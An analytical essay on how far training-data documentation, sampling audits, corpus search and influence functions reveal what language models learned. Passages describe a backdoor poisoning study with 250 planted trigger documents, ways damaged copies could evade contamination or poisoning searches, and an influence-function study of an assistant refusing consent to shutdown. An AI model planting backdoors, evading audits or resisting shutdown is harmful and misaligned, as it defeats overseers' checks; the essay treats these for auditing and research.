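Neither company names any website it crawled, although the form requires a list. OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". In August, the AI Accountability Lab found no developer that named its sites. The Commission's wording may be part of the reason, because its notice describes the list as being "in a summarised narrative form", while the form requires domain names.

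OpenAI's entry for Common Crawl is also incomplete. The archive comes in dated snapshots, and OpenAI does not specify which ones it used or how it selected pages from them. The official form offers only "yes" and "no" for licensing agreements, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. OpenAI writes that its measures for removing illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, so a reader cannot tell which of them it applied to this model.

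The dates are puzzling too. OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before the company existed. It may have obtained older material from somebody else, but it doesn't explain the date. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the start of the company's data collection at about 2018. In five short paragraphs covering all its systems, the company gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that they may include copyrighted and personal material.

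The list of models that generated synthetic data is more informative because it shows that part of what GPT-6 Astra learned came through three earlier generations of OpenAI models. A reader would therefore need those models' summaries too. The AI Accountability Lab has found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for two other versions, Sol and Terra.

### Sources, contents and reasons

Even a perfect summary of sources would reveal little about their contents. A large site can hold millions of pages by different people, and its name does not show which pages remained after filtering. The European list also ranks sites by volume, so a developer could comply while omitting a site far below the top 10%, even if one of its pages contained a leaked patient record or a recipe for a nerve agent. A complete list of documents would still not show what the model had learned from them.

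Orr (2026) raises a different objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*: a dataset's contents do not explain why anyone chose them. Outsiders do not know how the big companies' crawlers find and prioritize new pages. Those choices can fill a corpus with older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers build datasets by trial and error but document them afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides where they could have chosen differently. In Orr's view, more detailed lists would not fix this unless developers also disclosed their reasons.

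This criticism applies to the European form, which has no field for why a developer preferred one source to another. It applies less to California's law, which requires developers to explain why they cleaned or processed their data. It hardly applies to the original proposals, since Gebru and colleagues began their questions with the motivation for a dataset, and Bender and Friedman began with the rationale for selecting texts. Lawmakers could restore those questions, though companies could answer them as vaguely as they now answer the one about domains.

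### Claims that need no list of abilities

Supporters can reply that documentation was meant for purposes other than listing a model's abilities. The Commission's stated aims include helping people enforce copyright and data protection law and businesses judge whether the data is diverse enough for their purposes. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied a book needs a reliable record of sources, but doesn't need to know what the model learned from the book.

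Without a record that everyone trusts, what a model was trained on can be disputed, as in a copyright case against Meta. The company had disclosed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said that figure "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Testing the model might show that it can recite an article from a tenth issue, but Meta might have copied that issue even if the model can't recite it.

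Even the present summaries help somewhat with privacy. A site owner who learns the name GPTBot can block that crawler from future visits, and a ChatGPT user can find out how to keep conversations out of training, though neither step removes anything from a model that has already been trained. The summaries help less with bias. A company planning a service in Breton learns that Anthropic deliberately included the language, but not how much Breton text there was or how well the model writes it.

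The reply therefore works best for copyright, but copyright also gives companies a reason to be vague. Orr notes that lawsuits have encouraged secrecy about datasets, and the owner of any domain on a published list could sue. More detailed summaries will probably have to come from regulators and courts.

Documentation is most useful for listing what a model has learned when the training data comes from a small, fixed set of sources. If a developer trains a small model only on a named collection of tax manuals and keeps reliable records, a hospital can be confident that the model has memorized no patient files. The hospital could not be confident of this if it knew only that the model was trained on Common Crawl.

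## The case for auditing samples of the data

Someone who knows only that a developer used Common Crawl can learn much more by reading a random sample of its pages. Supporters of this method, called a *sampling audit*, argue that people can find out what is in a corpus without reading all of it. The margin of error of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If a tenth of 10,000 randomly chosen documents are advertisements, the share of advertisements in the whole corpus is very probably between 9.4% and 10.6%, whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. Auditors therefore don't need larger samples as training data grows. Most companies keep their corpora private, so outsiders can audit only public datasets, but developers could audit their own.

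### A hundred lines per language

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited five public collections of web text by drawing up to 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language parts. Fifty-one volunteers marked the lines as usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and flagged mistranslations where a collection paired sentences with translations. They found no usable lines in 15 parts, and less than half the text was usable in 87. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4, one of the five collections, was Twi, a language of Ghana.

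The volunteers read at most 0.002% of the sentences in any collection. A native speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 clean lines of English, while an unfamiliar language could take two hours. With samples this small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for a part in which half the lines are usable. But an auditor doesn't need a precise estimate to reject a part that has no good lines.

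The sampling method mattered as much as the sample size. Kreutzer and colleagues caught the bad parts because they sampled each language separately (stratified sampling). If they had sampled mC4 as a whole, over 63% of the lines would have come from its eight largest languages, where the text was nearly perfect. In mC4, 93% of the audited text was usable when languages were weighted by size, but 72% when every language counted equally. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes later efforts by the makers of OSCAR, another of the five collections, to fix some of the faults.

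### What a filter threw away

Auditors can also sample the text that developers discard. The makers of C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents, used the list of about 400 banned words to filter it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines both the text they kept and the text they removed.

Dodge and colleagues counted tokens by website for the whole C4 corpus, since this takes little computation. The largest single source was Google's patent site, and 34 million tokens came from US military sites. They used samples when they had to look up each page in an outside database. They estimated from 175,000 random web addresses that 51% of the pages were on servers in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US. They also looked up a million addresses in the Internet Archive and estimated that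 92% of the text dated from 2011 to 2019. However, the Archive had no record of about a third of C4's pages, and a larger sample would not have filled that gap.

The list of banned words had removed about 30 million documents. Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Bender and Gebru had warned that the list would remove harmless pages, and this sample showed that it did so on a large scale. Dodge and colleagues thought C4 probably contained personal data too, but did not measure how much.

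### From 168 résumés to 136,000

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) measured personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it. That was still 12.8 million images, too many for people to look at, so software picked out the ones that might contain personal data and people checked those.

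The software looked for résumés by searching the text inside the images for words such as "curriculum vitae". It found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 were still online. The researchers judged that 805 of these were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They matched 168 of the 805 to a real person's online profile. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such documents in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. Most of the 168 included contact details such as a phone number or postal address, and many included a date of birth.

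Hong and colleagues also tested the software that the dataset's makers had used to find and blur faces, by running a second face detector on 100,000 random images. The second detector found a face in 1,445 images where the first program had found none, and the researchers confirmed that 854 of these showed real people. This implies that the full dataset contains between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces.

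These intervals account only for sampling error. The count would have missed a résumé in Turkish, or one without any of the keywords, so Hong and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds.

### Finding spam without a list of keywords

Keywords work badly for finding spam on the Chinese web because its vocabulary keeps changing. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. The researchers took a small sample of a corpus and ran byte-pair encoding on it, which developers use to build a model's vocabulary of tokens. Byte-pair encoding repeatedly joins characters that often appear side by side, so a phrase that spammers repeat often enough becomes a single token, even if no auditor has heard of it. The researchers' software then counted the tokens and looked each one up on the web. A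 language model used the search results to assign each token to one of six categories: normal, adult, gambling, gaming, online video or anomalous. Its choices matched expert labels 97% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by comparing samples with a full corpus. A 0.25% sample reproduced the shares of the categories with a relative error of 4.25%, and the analysis ran 148 times faster. But the sample yielded only 77% of the tokens that the full corpus did. This shortfall matters more to anyone compiling an inventory, because the inventory would miss nearly a quarter of the items.

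The researchers then audited 11 Chinese corpora. The five categories other than normal made up between 0.5% and 83% of the tokens, and OSCAR had the highest share. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the figure fluctuated between 35% and 63% from 2021 to 2025 and reached 80% in 2026. These percentages count only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter, so the share of documents that are spam is probably much lower.

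OSCAR had done well in the earlier audit, where 87% of its lines were usable on average across languages. The two groups examined different releases and used different criteria. Kreutzer and colleagues mainly checked whether a line was real text in the right language, so a casino advertisement can pass.

### When a sample comes back clean

These auditors all found the kind of thing they were looking for. But a hospital that checks a corpus for its patients' records hopes to find none, so it needs to know how much it can conclude from a sample that contains none.

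Suppose that a share *p* of the documents contain patient records. A randomly chosen document is free of them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such documents are all free of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a corpus of a billion documents, assuming a reader spends one minute per document and works 2,000 hours a year.

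| Random documents read, all clean | Upper limit on the share | Instances the corpus may still contain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million | Under two hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | One month |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 12 million | 0.000025% | 250 | 100 years |

After a month of reading, the hospital could be confident that patient records are not common in the corpus, but there might still be 300,000 of them. As a corpus grows, the limit on their share stays the same, so the number of documents it allows grows in proportion.

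### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether a few hundred documents among a billion can noticeably affect a model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

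Planting 100 documents was not enough for the attack to succeed, but planting 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, and their share of the corpus made little difference.

Sampling is good at estimating how common something is in the data, but poor at finding rare documents. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 planted documents from a billion, an auditor would need about 12 million random documents, which would take a century to read. The auditor would also have to recognize the planted document as part of an attack, which is hard because the web is full of harmless gibberish.

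Anthropic cautions that the experiment's result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The planted documents were designed to teach one simple association, so 250 ordinary pages about an obscure chemical might have much less effect. But an auditor can no longer assume that material is harmless just because it makes up a tiny share of the corpus.

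### Searching where the trouble is likely to be

Supporters of audits can reply that samples don't have to be random. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public index of more than 5.85 billion images and captions that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, the non-profit behind the index, had already run its own filters for illegal content. A press report in the AI Incident Database explains that random sampling would have been impractical and that most American institutions cannot legally view such images.

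*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a software search that compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, looked for close neighbours of suspicious images, and applied classifiers. The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed roughly 1,000 of them, according to the Marshall Independent's *Study shows AI image generators being trained on explicit photos of children* (2023). At that rate, about one suspected image in 1.8 million, a random sample would have needed some 5.5 million images for a 95% chance of including one. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child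 Sexual Abuse*.

A classifier can help in the same way with text. Suppose one flags a million documents out of a billion, including 200 of the 250 that matter. One in 5,000 flagged documents then matters, and an auditor who reads 15,000 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes about six weeks, compared with a century without the classifier. Developers use similar classifiers to filter out hazardous topics before training.

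The other 50 documents are among the 999 million that the classifier did not flag, and the auditor does not know how many it missed. To estimate that number, the auditor would have to sample the unflagged documents at random. If a sample of 10,000 contained none, the auditor again could not rule out 300,000 missed documents.

Targeted searches also suffer from availability bias, because somebody has to define the target. Fingerprints find only copies of images that are already on a list, and classifiers tend to find items that resemble their training examples. Zhang and colleagues show how easily a search can miss a new item. The Chinese words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" are harmless separately, but together they are the name of a gambling brand. Their method can detect such a phrase if it is frequent, but must then assign it to one of six categories, none of which is meant for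 private data or weapons. Lists also transfer poorly between corpora. Of the 106,671 spam tokens they found, 96% appeared in only one of the 11 corpora.

Auditors also miss things in languages they cannot read. In one of the collections that Kreutzer and colleagues examined, volunteers who did not speak a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. That is good enough to identify a worthless corpus, but someone who needs a dictionary to recognize Bambara will not notice that a paragraph explains how to make a poison. Hiring speakers of every language on the corpus's list would help, but the list can be wrong. For example, mC4 had Twi text labeled as Hawaiian, where an auditor checking the Twi would have had no reason to look. A search of the whole corpus for a few common Twi words would have found it.

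## The case for making the whole corpus searchable

A search engine for training data could find mislabelled Twi, or any other wording a searcher can supply. Software goes through the corpus once and builds a *full-text index*, a data structure that lets it find every occurrence of a string without rereading the text. Supporters argue that this removes the need to sample, because the index covers every token and gives exact counts. If an auditor searches for a patient's full name and gets no results, that exact string occurs nowhere in the indexed text.

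### Indexing six words

Most search engines use an *inverted index*, which resembles the index at the back of a book. For the phrase "to be or not to be", with the words numbered from 1 to 6, it has four entries:

- be: 2, 6
- not: 4
- or: 3
- to: 1, 5

To find "to be", the software looks up both words and keeps the places where "be" comes directly after "to". That happens at positions 1 and 5, so the phrase occurs twice. The software can also allow a gap between the words, or ignore capitals and accents.

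To build a *suffix array*, software treats the text as one long string, takes the stretch from each position to the end, and sorts these stretches alphabetically.

| Rank | Starts at | Text from there to the end | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be | to |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be | to |
| 3 | 4 | not to be | or |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be | be |
| 5 | 5 | to be | not |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be | (none) |

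The suffix array lists the starting positions in this order: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so "to be" occupies ranks 5 and 6. To find them, the software compares the phrase with the text starting at the middle position in the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 such steps.

The sorted order also helps with partial matches. A search for "to be or not to see" ends up just after rank 6, and comparing it with the entry at that rank shows that the first five words occur in the text.

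### Storage and speed at trillions of tokens

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) used suffix arrays to index four public corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the array. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took up 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. Counting how often a phrase occurs takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand. At the same rate of storage, an index of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would need 231 terabytes of disk.

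Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made the index much smaller by using the FM-index, a technique biologists often use. An FM-index replaces the text with the last column of the table above, but with single characters instead of words. Identical characters tend to end up together in that column, as the two "to"s do, so the column compresses well, and software can rebuild the original text from it. The index also keeps only one in 32 entries of the suffix array, and software computes the others when a search needs them. The whole index takes up 44% as much space as the corpus.

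Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Searches are slower than with a full suffix array. They take under half a second for a few characters and up to 25 seconds for a thousand.

Inverted indexes also work at this scale. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) used Elasticsearch, a common business search program, to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the training data of the open Swiss model Apertus. The indexes were 1.1 to 2.8 times as large as the text. The whole project took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus, so a company that can afford to train a model can also index its data.

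### From keyword search to tracing answers

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) made the 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus of BLOOM, an early open model, searchable by exact or approximate match. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar and colleagues) combines an inverted index with programs that scan a whole corpus and count things in it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts its search from a model's answer, so the user doesn't have to type a query. The tool uses the neighbour comparison described above to find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer from Olmo 2, which was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. In one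 example, the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and a line of its calculation appeared verbatim in its later training data. The developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

Documents that share wording with a model's answer can also be irrelevant to it. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked Olmo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can develop from helping trauma victims. The answer listed "anxiety, depression, burnout" among the symptoms, and OLMoTrace matched those words to documents about perfectionism and doctors' mental health.

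InfiniSearch, published in November 2026, is designed to search by meaning. A language model generates synonyms and related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma. The software combines these into searches that infini-gram can run, and two small models then rank the documents by relevance to the original question. For the trauma example, the best OLMoTrace document for each claim ranked 85th on average in the combined ranking. This is a single case study, but InfiniSearch also did well on standard retrieval tests.

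| Tool | Largest corpus | Type of match | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS Search Tool (2023) | 1.6 terabytes | Exact or approximate | Open code |
| What's In My Big Data (2023) | 35 terabytes in ten corpora | Exact, with AND and OR | Open code |
| Infini-gram (2024) | 5 trillion tokens in four corpora | Exact, with AND and OR | Public website |
| Infini-gram mini (2025) | 46 terabytes | Exact, including capitals | Website launched in 2025 |
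| OLMoTrace (2025) | 4.6 trillion tokens | Exact, starting from a model's answer | Public website for Olmo models |
| Apertus index (2025) | 8.6 trillion tokens | Phrases with gaps, approximate, AND and OR | Open code |
| InfiniSearch (2026) | 4.6 trillion tokens | Related terms, ranked by meaning | Open code, relies on infini-gram's public index |

Open code doesn't guarantee a working service. Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that by late 2026, outsiders could use the first two tools only by hosting the indexes themselves, if at all. They knew of only one public index of a corpus this large, Infini-gram's.

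### What searches have found

Some of the discoveries are odd. Elazar and colleagues found that OSCAR contained 1.8 million copies of a notice asking visitors to register before logging in. The longest document in both RedPajama and another corpus, The Pile, was an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens.

They also searched for personal data by its format, since every email address has an @ sign and a domain. They estimated that the English part of mC4 contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. When they checked 100 random matches of each kind, 92% of the email matches were genuine, but only 66% of the phone number matches were. This kind of search doesn't require knowing any particular address beforehand, but it works only for data with a recognizable format, which a medical history written in ordinary prose doesn't have.

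Test questions are easier to search for because their exact wording is public. They matter to anyone compiling an inventory, because a model may pass a test by remembering the answers. Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in a corpus:

contamination = (pieces found in the corpus) / (all pieces of the question)

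In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, contamination (test material appearing in the training data) affected 27.7% of the questions sampled from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and 40.1% of the entries from SQuAD, a reading test. In 83% of the contaminated cases, the correct answer appeared with the question in the same form as in the test. Tests that are clean when new can become contaminated later. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had no contamination in DCLM-baseline, but 0.9% of its questions turned up in a web crawl from January 2025 and 2% in another soon afterwards.

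Counts of dangerous words are harder to interpret. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus data for 17 substances taken from a book on chemical weapons and found nearly 3 million English documents. Many mentioned only common chemicals such as glycerine and nitric acid, mostly in harmless contexts. The rarer terms, which are closely tied to weapons, also appeared in substantial numbers in other languages. An investigator can use the counts to decide where to start reading, but not to determine how many documents contain usable instructions.

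### Knowing what to type

Search is most useful to someone who already has a list of what should not be in the corpus. At 20 milliseconds per search, a hospital could look up a million patients' names in RedPajama in under six hours. It could exclude other people with the same names by requiring the patient's date of birth to appear nearby. An auditor could find all 250 planted documents in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues with one search, but only if they already knew the trigger phrase.

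Even with a good list, exact search misses altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match. Short snippets often contained no renamed variable, so OLMoTrace did well on them. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, it could match only short fragments that many programs share, and it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

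An inverted index that ignores capitals and allows gaps catches more variants, but not a full paraphrase. Finding translations requires a separate list of terms for each language. For the chemical terms, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues concentrated on languages likely to be used in Switzerland, so their lists would not help find a recipe in Bambara.

Adding related terms to a search finds more of the relevant documents, but not all of them. On one retrieval test, the main terms of a question matched 70% of the relevant documents, and Claude Opus 4.6's additions raised this to 85%. However, those terms also matched millions of irrelevant documents per question, and the 1,000 results that InfiniSearch kept contained only 39% of the relevant ones. That is enough to find good examples of a subject, but finding none would be weak evidence that the subject is absent from the corpus.

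### Corpora that outsiders cannot search

None of these tools searches the training data of Claude, GPT or Gemini, which their makers keep private. Outsiders can search public corpora such as Common Crawl, but they don't know which pages a company kept.

The companies could run such searches themselves, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider holds the full training data. But a public search page can display personal or copyrighted text to anyone who looks for it. Ruckdeschel and colleagues warn that it can also expose non-commercial projects to lawsuits over their data, which gives the most open developers a reason to become less open.

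### Deleted passages that came back

Even a perfect search of a complete corpus can be misleading about what a model will produce. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether deleting a passage from the training data stops a model from reciting it. (Ken Liu led this study. Jiacheng Liu led the work on infini-gram and OLMoTrace.)

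Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. When given the first 25 tokens of each training document, the model produced the next 25 exactly for about 152,000 documents. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages, which removed only 0.05% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Results were similar for models ranging from 350 million to 2.8 billion weights.

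The main reason for making the whole corpus searchable was that it contained near-copies. The researchers searched it for text similar to a few randomly chosen passages and found near-copies of every one. Many passages came from templates. One genealogy site, for example, repeats the same questions about origins and coats of arms for each surname, so a model can learn the wording from the pages about other families.

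Next, the researchers deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorized passage. This removed 31% of the corpus, but a new model trained on the rest still completed about 1% of the passages. Most of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion test with 1,000 passages that a small Olmo model had memorized. Software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the memorized texts, and such texts exist in many slightly different versions.

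Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without showing them an intact copy. They chose recent texts that the models could not have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. A person can easily read "THIS Is A stRing", but its tokens can be completely different from those of the normal spelling. After brief further training on the damaged copies, many of the models could recite the originals. Even the smallest, with half a billion weights, could do so when about half the tokens in each copy were random. The models mostly failed to learn a text from copies cut into short pieces.

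A dishonest developer could use this method to train a model on test questions and still pass a check for overlapping text. Someone planting harmful documents could use it to evade a search.

### What counts as being in the training set

Developers usually count a passage as a member of the training set if some run of *n* consecutive tokens from it also occurs in a training document. Whether a passage counts therefore depends on *n*. If *n* is 50, the deleted passages were not in the second training set, although the model could recite 40% of them. If *n* is 5, everyday phrases create overlaps between unrelated texts, and the definition still misses the copies with every other token replaced. When checking for test questions, Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3, and OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4.

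In the talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) gives the example of a writer, Paul, who suspects that a company trained a model on one of his articles. A court orders the company to hand over its data, and Paul receives 10 trillion tokens. He can search for his sentences, but it isn't clear whether a paraphrase, a copy with the wrong capitalization, or a Chinese translation should count. Software could compare the passages by meaning instead, but Liu considers this too expensive for trillions of tokens.

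The right definition also depends on who is asking. A writer may care mostly about the wording, so exact search serves writers better than it serves a hospital, which cares about a patient's diagnosis however someone phrased it, or a government, which cares about a recipe in any language.

Liu and colleagues still regard a long word-for-word completion as strong evidence that something very similar was in the training data. They found no case of a model creatively reinventing a deleted passage, though their largest model was tiny by current standards. On this evidence, deleting the only page that contains a private address would probably stop a model from producing it. But a model could still produce a widely repeated recipe after one copy was deleted, so a searcher who then found no exact matches would be wrong to conclude otherwise.

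## The case for tracing abilities to their training data

Search tools such as OLMoTrace find text that resembles a model's answer, but resemblance is weak evidence that the text caused the answer. Supporters of *training-data attribution* argue that an auditor needs to know which documents gave the model the ability to produce an output. To make a model unable to design a nerve agent, a developer has to find the text it learned this from, which may be ordinary chemistry lessons that never mention weapons.

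*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive from corroborative attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, like those cited in a footnote. Contributive attribution finds the data that shaped the model's behaviour. For example, a page published after training ended can only corroborate an answer.

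### Retraining without one document

The ideal test is to train a model, delete one document from the data, train a second model in the same way, and compare the two. If the second model gives an output a lower probability, the document supported that output. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining.

Measuring a document's effect by retraining the model without it requires a complete training run for every document. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with only 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and a typical run took 23 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Testing every sentence this way would take more than 6,000 years on that chip.

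Even with unlimited computing power, retraining a model without a document may not show what that document contributed. If ten pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, although together they taught the model the fact. Training also involves some randomness, which can hide the small effect of one document.

### Estimating the effect

*Influence functions* estimate the result of retraining from a single trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give in full, has three steps:

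1. Add a small multiple ε of the loss on document *z* to the average loss over all N documents. Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0, and deleting *z* corresponds to ε = −1/N.
2. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, the pulls of all the documents on the weights cancel out. Changing ε slightly upsets this balance, and the weights shift until they balance again. The shift is larger if *z* pulls hard and smaller if the loss curves steeply.
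3. Multiply the shift in each weight by the sensitivity of the output's loss to that weight, and add up the results.

For deleting *z*, this gives

change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/N) × g(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*z*)

Here *q* is the query, a prompt together with the model's output. The gradient g(*z*) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on *z* rises as that weight increases, and g(*q*) is the same list for the query. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the average training loss curves, with a row and a column for every weight. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. A positive result means that deleting *z* would make the output less likely.

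A model with a single weight *w* illustrates the estimate. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)². Training sets *w* to their average, 5. The gradient for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting 9 will shift *w* by −4/3, to about 3.7. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the predicted shift is a third too small. With a thousand numbers, the error would be only 0.1%.

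### Making the estimate affordable

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) handled models of this size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two small tables, one for the signals going into the layer and one for the error signals coming back, and then adjusts the result to fit measured curvature. The largest model anyone had previously analysed with influence functions had 300 million weights.

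The gradients also take a lot of storage and computation, because each document's gradient has one number for every weight in the model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each gradient from billions of numbers to about 65,000 by random projection, which roughly preserves the products in the formula. They could store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every query.

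A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached the lowest possible loss, but language model developers stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues explain that, with some adjustments, the formula instead estimates how the finished model would change if someone trained it slightly more on *z* while keeping its weights and outputs close to their present values. They expect the estimate to miss major reorganizations that happened during training.

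### Stating a fact and teaching it

Grosse and colleagues examined a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but were about unrelated subjects, including colonial bishops. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to its computer, Hal. Another described a man near death in a desert. These passages share the theme of survival with the conversation but few of its words, so a text search would probably have missed them.

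The same study found that a training passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on the 160 billion tokens of C4 and traced 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and counts rare words more heavily. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to answer correctly after one extra training step on them.

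Many of the influential passages did not contain the fact. Some strengthened the model's general associations with a name or with the kind of answer a question calls for. For example, a page about other American colleges could make "USA" a likelier answer without mentioning Carleton. The influential passages and the passages containing the fact overlapped more in larger models and after longer training.

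### Procedures learned from many documents

Reasoning depends even less on documents that contain the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking the whole pretraining corpus for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents. They used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model.

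For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one calculation usually helped with others of the same type that used different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the top documents included formulas and computer code for calculating slopes. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

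Deleting any single page would not remove this skill. This evidence covers only simple mathematics, but *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the general idea with a training experiment. Models that first trained on abstract, structured data from algorithmic tasks learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics afterwards.

### Training with and without the evidence

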